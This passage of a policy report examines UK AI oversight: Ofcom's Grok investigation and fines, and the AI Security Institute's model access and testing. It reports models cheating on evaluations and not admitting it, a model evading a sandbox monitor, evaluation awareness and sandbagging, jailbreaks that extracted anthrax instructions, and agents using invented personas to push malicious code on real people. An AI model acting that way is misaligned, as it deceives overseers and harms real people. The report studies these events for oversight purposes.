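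These orders could be unusually effective against AI services that depend on another company's model. If supplying a model counts as providing an ancillary service, as the wording suggests, a court could order the supplier to stop serving a companion app that broke the law. The app would lose its chatbot everywhere unless the supplier could cut off only British users, which the Act prefers where possible. A service that had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, would have no model supplier to cut off.

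### The investigation of X

In late 2025 users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into the network, would edit photographs of people to remove their clothes. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* described how users made realistic sexual images of women and children with Grok, which then spread across X.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met that deadline, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, the provider of X. Ofcom's public case record, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that the investigation initially covered the company's risk assessments and how it protected users from illegal content, protected children from pornography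 and handled complaints.

The following week Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests and continued to send more. Ofcom (2026) mentioned no interviews, audits or inspections in its 3 February update. By then X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to deal with the problem.

The February update also explained why Ofcom was not investigating xAI over the separate Grok service. On X, Grok's pictures could spread to other users, so X had duties to assess that risk and to remove illegal images quickly. On the standalone service, a user could ask for the same picture and receive it privately, so Ofcom could apply only the rule on age checks for pornography. Ofcom was considering whether xAI had broken that rule, but it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images.

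An adult who proved his age could therefore have used the standalone service to make an illegal image of a colleague without xAI breaching any duty under the Act. The user might be committing a crime, since from 6 February it was an offence to create or request such an image, but that was a matter for the police. Ofcom could still question xAI, and said it was continuing to demand answers about the risks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was less restricted. On 3 February it opened an investigation of X and xAI that covered both the development and use of Grok, because both can involve personal data.

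Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October. It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. Ofcom said this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the children's duties without deciding whether X had broken them. Ofcom kept the part of the case about illegal content and said that narrowing the case would let it progress in a timely way.

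The October changes did not settle whether Grok itself was safe. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had still been generating sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok at that time.

In early December the investigation was still open. Ofcom had been gathering evidence for almost eleven months and had not published a provisional decision. Even if it issues one soon, X will have the right to respond in full before a final decision and could then appeal.

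### "Nudification" sites and companion chatbots

Ofcom has finished at least one case against an AI service, the "nudification" site Undress.cc, run by Itai Tech. The investigation was part of a programme, begun in January 2025, to make pornography providers check their users' ages. Figueiredo (2025) reported the investigation on 9 May in *Deepfake app and porn site probed by UK watchdog over age verification*.

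On 20 November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. When setting the larger fine, Ofcom took into account that the company had blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* confirmed that people in the UK could not reach the site. Ofcom passes the money from such fines to the Treasury.

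Ofcom fined Itai Tech for failing to check that its users were over 18, which had little to do with what made the site harmful. Age checks would not have helped the women whose photographs the site altered. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with the product itself by banning the making and supply of nudification tools, but it does so through the criminal law.

Ofcom used the same rule on age checks against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot with artificial characters. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* described an investigation into whether children could reach pornographic material there. The rule lets Ofcom examine a companion service that might otherwise fall outside the Act, but the case can cover only pornography and age checks, not whether the characters encourage self-harm or make users dependent on them.

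### How well the powers have worked

The Itai Tech case took a little over six months, against a small company that had already left the British market. The X case has taken much longer and hasn't reached even a provisional decision. Some delay comes from fairness, since a company facing a fine of up to a tenth of its revenue needs time to answer. Ofcom must also expect to defend its decision in court. But AI products change quickly, and Grok as it was in January 2026 may no longer exist when Ofcom reaches a decision about it. The Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has doubled every five months, which would mean about two doublings since Ofcom opened the X case.

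Ofcom has collected very little of the money it is owed. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers, according to Griffiths. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths did not name them, but they may well be Itai Tech, fined £55,000, and the pornography company First Time Videos, whose £80,000 fine was reported in Digital Watch's *Ofcom fines adult site over age check failures*, since those two fines add up to exactly £135,000.

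Whether a company changes its service is probably a better measure of success than whether it pays a fine. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and reported that the provider had introduced the checks. X fixed its age restrictions without being fined. Both changes gave children some protection. Ofcom has had less success with information requests. Itai Tech and the pornography provider both failed to answer them, and the extra fines of £5,000 and £30,000 were small beside the main penalties, so a company might reasonably conclude that ignoring a request costs little.

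Foreign companies are the hardest to punish. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, Ofcom must find out who owns the company and may then need a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths wrote that some providers had deliberately set themselves up to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating in places where the company register contains little information.

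Court orders do not solve this problem, because Ofcom can obtain one only while a breach is continuing. A site can break the law for a year, block British visitors when Ofcom intervenes and leave its fine unpaid. Ofcom then cannot obtain an order against it, although the site could lift the block the next day. Griffiths suggested letting courts make orders in advance against such sites and against companies that refuse to pay. He also suggested orders that extend automatically to copies of a banned site, and a lower standard of evidence for interim orders, which he wrote currently need about as much evidence as full ones.

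His most ambitious suggestion was to let Ofcom order urgent action without going to court first. When the Grok images appeared, Ofcom could ask X to act and could start an investigation, but it could not order X to switch off the image tool that week.

These results come mostly from small foreign websites, so they are weak evidence of how a leading AI company would respond. Griffiths expected larger firms to be more likely to pay, and they usually have British assets that Ofcom could pursue. They can also afford to contest every stage of a case. Ofcom's investigation of X is the closest test so far of its powers against a large company with its own AI model, and Ofcom has promised another update before the end of 2026.

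## How the AI Security Institute gets access to models and tests them

The AI Security Institute can only ask a company to hand over information or run a test, whereas Ofcom can order it to. Developers have mostly agreed, and the Institute usually tests the leading models before their release, often with the safeguards switched off. In 2026, however, Anthropic withheld one model from the Institute, and the White House asked two developers to withhold others.

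### The agreements

The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. All three include a commitment to work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's review of 2025. A memorandum of understanding records what two sides intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. AISI later announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

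By February 2024, the Institute had begun testing models before their release. Later that year, it and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with the two institutes in October 2025. The lawyer Tom Whittaker described these collaborations as voluntary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

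### What a developer hands over

When a developer agrees to let the Institute test a model before release, testers need more than the version meant for the public. That version refuses dangerous requests, so testing it alone would show how well it refuses but much less about what it can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, lists what the Institute needs. It wants a "helpful only" version, which does not refuse, as well as the public one. It also wants to turn safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training on a particular subject. It wants regular discussions with the developer's own testers too, because they know which techniques bring out the model's full abilities.

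Anthropic has given more access than this. It said in September 2025 that it had provided government researchers with models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers also looked for ways around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found.

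The Institute has fuller access to some models than to others. Its July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, examined the written reasoning that models produce while they work. The Institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of the study because it did not have full access to their reasoning. A body with a power like Ofcom's to demand information could have required that access.

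Each side also has secrets to protect. A leak could reveal an unreleased product to the developer's competitors. If developers saw all the Institute's tests, they could prepare a model for them, so the Institute seeks guarantees that developers will not log what its testers do. It uses a code name for each main company and each pre-release exercise, and gives staff only the information they need.

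### The tests

The Institute designs its tests before it receives the model. Its staff write and approve the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, leaving gaps for the results. This saves time when a release is close. It also makes it harder for staff to choose the most striking result afterwards and build the report around it.

In 2024 the Institute was piloting three levels of testing, with worrying results at one level leading to the next.

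| Level | What it involves | When the Institute uses it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tests tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some work by experts | When light tests suggest a relevant rise in capability | One to two weeks |
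| Elevated | Extensive work by experts, sometimes with trials on human volunteers | After a large jump in capability or a worrying standard result | Several weeks |

A developer with a launch date may not allow several weeks for testing, so the most dangerous models might not get the most thorough tests. The Institute considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but had not decided how similar the two would have to be.

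For chemistry and biology, the Institute asks a model large sets of questions, and another AI model marks the answers using a mark scheme written by experts. By December 2025 some models were outperforming PhD-level researchers in tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A high score does not prove that a model would help a novice make a weapon, because practical work requires more than knowledge. The Institute therefore sometimes runs "uplift" studies that compare how well people do a task with AI and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and they are too slow to cover every subject.

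To test safeguards, specialists try to make the public version of a model answer requests it should refuse. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around every system they tested. In February 2026 the Institute published an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems, so the hours specialists needed may overstate the effort an attacker needs.

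Autonomy tests measure whether a model could act outside human control. The Institute has built one set of tasks for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and another for breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It is harder to measure whether a model would choose to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. One was a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released.

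Staff then have to check that the results are real. Every model in the cheating study sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system outside the task. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Institute says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, but this takes time, which is already short before a release.

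### Three results from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The Institute tested the model's hacking skills in two ways, which it described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In the first kind of test, a model must break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind uses a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The Institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete all 32. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

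A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the increase could be chance. More convincing evidence of progress is that the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

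These ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. However, the tests may have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited how much text it could process in each attempt and its performance was still improving at the limit.

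The Institute also tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete. In December 2025 it reported that this time was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to five months, the figure the AI minister cited to Parliament. The estimate comes from a narrow set of tasks, and the Institute later found that the apparent rate of progress changes when models are allowed more computing power. The estimate is good evidence that models' hacking ability is growing quickly, but the exact rate is less certain.

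The third result concerns whether people can still tell what a model is doing. Developers increasingly let agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and use other AI models to monitor them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on 2 December 2026 that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

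According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down its reasoning, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take a student about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot help if the model does not need to write its reasoning down.

In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Including them, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The 45% figure measures how well the model evades a monitor when it tries, not how often it would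 choose to. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

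Suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour. But if a model suspects a test in almost every run, the Institute has hardly any runs without suspicion to compare, and good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety. Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026 the Institute described an agent running in a sandbox that the Institute had tried to disguise. The agent still identified the Institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

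### What happens to the results

The Institute aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while the developer can still change the safeguards. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In 2024 it was still deciding how to tell developers about findings related to national security.

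The Institute publishes only some of its results, including blog posts and papers on individual models. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on research on more than 30 systems. The Institute sometimes conceals which model it tested. The December 2026 monitoring study included a model under the code name DERWENT and did not name its developer.

If a developer disagrees with a finding, no one has the power to settle the dispute. The Institute can try to persuade the company, inform ministers or publish its evidence, but the developer can still release the model.

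The House of Lords discussed such a case on 16 June 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two are essentially the same model, but Fable has stronger restrictions. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said the Institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model "regardless" and that voluntary co-operation was therefore "wholly insufficient". The peer asked for a law that would let the Institute delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model.

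The minister, who spoke for DSIT, confirmed that the Institute had tested both models before launch. She said that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves, and that basic security measures generally made such models less effective. She repeated that each regulator was best placed to understand the risks in its own sector. Another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the weakness. The minister replied that the Institute concentrated on its good relationships with developers, which let it test models and give feedback.

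Her answer did not address the main complaint. A regulator for banking or health can tell organisations in its sector how to use a model, but it cannot make the developer fix it. She also did not say whether the Institute had advised Anthropic to wait, or whether Anthropic had fixed anything before launch.

The peer's account still does not establish that Anthropic acted recklessly. The Institute has found a weakness in every system it has tested, so a ban on releasing any model with a known weakness would stop every release. Whether a release is reckless depends on how serious the weakness is and how easily someone could exploit it, and the exchange did not reveal either.

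The American government had meanwhile acted much faster. It could take a model off the market within hours, while Britain could only give advice. One peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models from everyone except US citizens. By the time of the debate they were unavailable worldwide. Another peer understood that the American government had acted because of security flaws, which may or may not have been the ones the Institute had found.

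### The Institute's own incident

Six weeks after that debate, the Institute lost control of one of its tests. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had been trying to insert malicious code into real, publicly used software.

The agent was taking part in a comparison of two cyber ranges, for which the Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people online and used them to press the software's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages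 that helped later agents reuse its accounts.

The Institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

The Institute had created much of the risk itself. The agents had open internet access, the developers' filters against hacking were off, and no system monitored the agents in real time. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without those mistakes.

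The Institute had also had a warning. A week before the alert, it published a study of cheating that described a model the Institute had accidentally given an impossible task. The model had run code on an outside service to try to reach the Institute's own systems. The Institute secured those systems further but still allowed open internet access in its cyber tests, and later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of this access quickly enough. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents that AI organisations reported that summer, including this one.

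The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. The Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and a monitor watches each test and can block an action. The Institute also checks that tasks have a legitimate solution. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes.

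Two reports on 23 October examined why the model had behaved this way. In one, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Institute recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

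The other report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), gives Anthropic's own analysis of the nine Mythos 5 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of the models' awareness of being tested. The answer matters for release decisions because only better training would make a model safer in ordinary use. No British body can require either organisation to produce more evidence.

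The Institute responded openly, publishing its first report within about a week and saying it would work with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. But both steps were voluntary, and the Institute led the investigation of its own mistakes. Developers who lend it a dangerous model have to trust it to contain the model, and the incident gave them a reason to doubt it.

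### Losing and regaining access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the Institute test it first. The decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the Institute, according to a *Financial Times* report that Ticong summarised on 10 September. The Cabinet Office replied only that the Institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

Neither side explained the decision at the time. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber testing after the July incident, which may have been part of the reason. It was also limiting the model to selected American organisations, but it had placed a similar limit on Mythos 5 and still let the Institute test it. Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, uses the same underlying model. The Institute could presumably test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only after release and with Fable 5.1's restrictions in place.

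On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the Institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

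This was a request rather than a published legal order, but neither company had much reason to defy it. In June the same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Britain could offer the companies expert testing and goodwill, but it had no legal power to compel them.

The request became public on 24 September. The *Daily Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. Access returned too late for the Institute to test the three models released on 22 September before they came out, but it could still study them afterwards.

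The Institute kept working during those days. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The interruption affected the Institute's access to new models, which matter most to its work because it tries to find dangers before the public encounters them.

### How dependable the access is

Few countries have had as good access to AI models as Britain. The minister told the Lords that the Institute was one of a handful of organisations that could test Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and the Institute has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Co-operation recovered after September. By early December the Institute had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the model's safeguards off,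 although Anthropic had withheld the previous Mythos model.

A regulator could obtain a model and documents through legal demands, but useful technical discussions depend partly on the company's willingness to help. Anthropic's staff, for example, explained unfinished safeguards to people whose job was to defeat them, and then changed the safeguards.

If access ended, the Institute could still download and test open-weight models without the developer's agreement. In July 2026 it found that the best recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Institute would therefore learn roughly what such capabilities looked like, but months after the leading developers had put them into use. It would learn little about the safeguards on closed models before those models were released.

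A British law could address a refusal by a company that wants to sell its models in Britain, but it would do less about a request from the White House. All the developers involved in the September dispute are American, and a company that received opposite instructions from the British and US governments would probably follow the US government's. Britain depends on diplomacy to resolve that problem, and in October 2026 access returned only after both companies had released their new models.

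Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the Institute could no longer take its access for granted. They suggested it do more work that relies less on early access, such as helping British companies that test AI systems and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. That would make the Institute less vulnerable to losing access, but the testing companies would have no right to see unreleased models either.

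On 13 October, two days after the report that access had returned, the Commons business and science committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the Institute. The Institute and senior officials also gave evidence at the session. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when it would act, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

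## Staff, money and skills at the two bodies

Ofcom is far larger than the AI Security Institute but has fewer AI specialists, and they have to cover a remit that runs from social media to postal services.

| Measure | Ofcom | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Well over 1,000, across all its sectors | More than 100 (2026) |
| Technical staff | About 100 technology experts (February 2026) | More than 100 (October 2026) |
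| Staff working on AI | About 60 AI and machine learning experts (February 2026) | Nearly all |
| Money | Mainly fees from the companies it regulates | Government spending: £360 million in total by May 2026, and a further £120 million announced in October |
| Pay and hiring | Employs its own staff, who are not civil servants | Civil service jobs with special pay rules, up to £145,000 below senior leadership (August 2026) |

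The headcounts are rough. Ofcom's figures come from evidence that Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, gave to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). He did not say whether the 60 AI experts were among the 100 technology experts or additional to them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, put the Institute at roughly 100 employees in May. That is probably too low, because the Institute's website reports more than 100 technical staff and also lists policy, operations and strategy teams.

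### Where the money comes from

Ofcom charges the companies it regulates. Under the Online Safety Act, providers whose worldwide revenue reaches a set threshold pay an annual fee towards the cost of Ofcom's online safety work. Telecoms companies and broadcasters pay towards the regulation of their own sectors.

Taxpayers fund the Institute. The Star compared the Institute's £360 million with the about $10 million that its American counterpart, CAISI, would receive in 2026. The British figure is a running total and the American one covers a single year, so the gap is smaller than it looks, though still large. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the extra £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards.

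Ministers have funded the Institute generously so far, but it has to keep persuading them to do so. When the government abolished DSIT in July, Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that a new department would take 12 months to get going, as Computer Weekly reported. He said that was equivalent to three generations of frontier models, and asked for reassurance that the Institute could keep its momentum. Ofcom is protected from some of this uncertainty because the companies it regulates keep paying its fees when ministers reorganise Whitehall.

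The October package also paid for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A research laboratory can accept that kind of help, but it would be awkward for a regulator to take it from companies it might later have to fine. Ofcom is also funded by the companies it regulates, but their fees are compulsory.

### How online safety paid for Ofcom's AI staff

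Ofcom hired most of its AI specialists before it had an online safety law to enforce. Ofcom (2023) told a Commons committee in September 2023 that early funding for its future online safety duties had let it build on its existing digital and AI skills. It employed more than 100 technology experts, including about 50 in data science and machine learning, more than a year before the first duties under the Online Safety Act took effect.

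Ofcom collects licence fees from users of radio spectrum, such as mobile networks, and normally passes most of the income to the Treasury. The government let it keep some of this money to prepare for online safety regulation. Schedule 10 to the Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to recover the same amount later through extra fees on online companies, so those companies pay for staff Ofcom hired before it could regulate them.

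Some of the recruits had built software to estimate people's ages from their faces or to detect fraud. Others had audited machine learning systems for bias, developed speech generators and studied voice cloning, or used AI to show what missing people might look like years later.

The number of AI specialists has since grown slowly, from about 50 in September 2023 to about 60 in February 2026, although Ofcom described the two groups slightly differently. The total number of technology experts barely changed, unless Breeze counted the AI experts separately. In the same period, the Act's main duties took effect and chatbots became a mass-market product.

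At the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether the regulators needed more resources, expertise, powers or guidance. Breeze replied for Ofcom that the biggest difficulty was the pace of change, especially in AI products, and that this was "a challenge that we are resourced to meet". He did not ask for more staff or money. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, did ask for more staff or money. Her commission's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, with only a small increase expected in the coming year. The Institute gained £120 million in October, about seven times the commission's annual budget.

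Breeze was describing Ofcom's job as it stood in February, before Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to standalone chatbots. In June, Ofcom (2026) wrote that it was also preparing for a role in data centre security under a bill then before Parliament. Breeze's answer was about AI products in the sectors Ofcom regulates, so it is not evidence that Ofcom has the staff to examine an unreleased frontier model.

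### What Ofcom's specialists do

Much of their work is measuring how well online services and their safety tools perform. Some websites use software to estimate a visitor's age from a photograph of their face, and by 2023 Ofcom was trialling a way to assess this software. An assessor can run the software on photographs of people of known ages, then count the children it passes as adults and the adults it turns away. This was a sensible skill to acquire early, since Ofcom's cases against the "nudification" site Undress.cc and the companion chatbot Novi both concerned age checks.

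Ofcom now has an Online Safety Technology Lab, where staff test tools such as content moderation systems and watermarks. A watermark is a signal embedded in an image that can identify it as AI-generated. In one experiment, Ofcom's engineers measured how far they could remove common types of watermark, and they published the results in a paper on labelling AI content. An earlier paper, on deepfakes, listed a dozen possible defences, including filters on what a model can produce and lower search rankings for sites that host deepfakes. Ofcom used this research in drafting its code of practice on fraudulent advertising.

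Other projects study how people use AI. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* examined AI search, drawing partly on a study of how British adults use it. Another project is looking at how describing chatbots in human terms affects people's trust in them.

The most recent example is Ofcom's research on AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Ofcom published it on 24 November 2026, when it still had no power to regulate many of these products. It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reported that 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gave the same figure for ages 11 to 17 only, and reported that 35% of child users talked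 to chatbots daily.

Among the children who used chatbots, 53% had used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. If both sets of figures cover the same ages, about 7% of online children had used a chatbot for company. The true number could be higher because, as Children of the Digital Age pointed out, a child who asks a chatbot for advice may not think of that as company. The survey could not show whether chatbots had harmed any of these children.

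Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the discussion paper published with the survey, considered risks that do not depend on a single harmful message. An AI companion might remember what a lonely child has told it, always offer reassurance and gradually replace the child's friends, without writing anything that a filter would block. Finding this kind of harm requires long conversations, so the fixed tests that Ofcom expects to order from companies would probably miss it.

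### What the Institute's staff do

The Institute's staff spend much of their time trying to make models misbehave, with the developers' agreement. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who was 25 in May, leads its red team, which simulates attacks. In a test The Star described that month, four experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

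Other staff build the tests. An AI Security Institute job advertisement from August, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, described a team that builds the Institute's cyber ranges and tests how well models can carry out AI research. The Institute also studies how people react to AI. In 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots could change users' political opinions, and its methods would suit research on AI companions.

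The Institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of its staff came from the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

The Institute released its main testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that puts them to the model and can give it tools such as a web browser, and a scorer that marks the results. In a test of whether a chatbot will help make a poison, the dataset would hold different wordings of the request, the solver would send each one, and the scorer would count the refusals. A tester can run the same test on another company's model without rewriting it.

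DSIT called Inspect "an international reference point" in its annual report for 2025 to 2026. The department was praising its own Institute, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri also wrote that AI safety non-profits around the world had adopted the Institute's tools. Inspect is open source, so Ofcom and the companies that either body tests can use it too.

### Pay and hiring

The Institute's pay is high for the civil service but low compared with AI companies. In August it advertised a job with a salary between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on experience. The top figure consists of a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which is a supplement for scarce skills. The job was outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists.

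Even so, The Star reported that many staff had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars, and that some described their time at the Institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Departures matter more in an enforcement case than in a two-week test, because a case as long as Ofcom's investigation of X slows down if the engineer who understands the evidence goes back to industry.

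Ofcom employs its own staff outside the civil service. It wrote that it attracts technical experts by offering hands-on work on regulatory problems, alongside lawyers and policy staff, and the chance to build "sustainable careers".

Hiring from AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Several of the Institute's leaders previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their experience is very useful in a research body, but a company facing a fine would look for signs that a rival's former employee had influenced the decision.

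### Which skills carry over

Skill in designing tests transfers best between the two bodies. Testers trying to remove a watermark or get around a chatbot's safety rules are in both cases trying to defeat a protection, and must decide how many attempts are enough and what counts as success. An Institute tester could help Ofcom assess a companion app within weeks. Ofcom's machine learning experts could run many of the Institute's automated tests, but would need training and practice to attack the best-protected models.

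The main difficulty with security clearance is the time it takes. The post advertised in August required SC clearance, a level of government vetting for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years. Some Ofcom staff presumably have clearance already, because Ofcom regulates the security of telephone networks and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, but an expert on age checks would have had little reason to get it.

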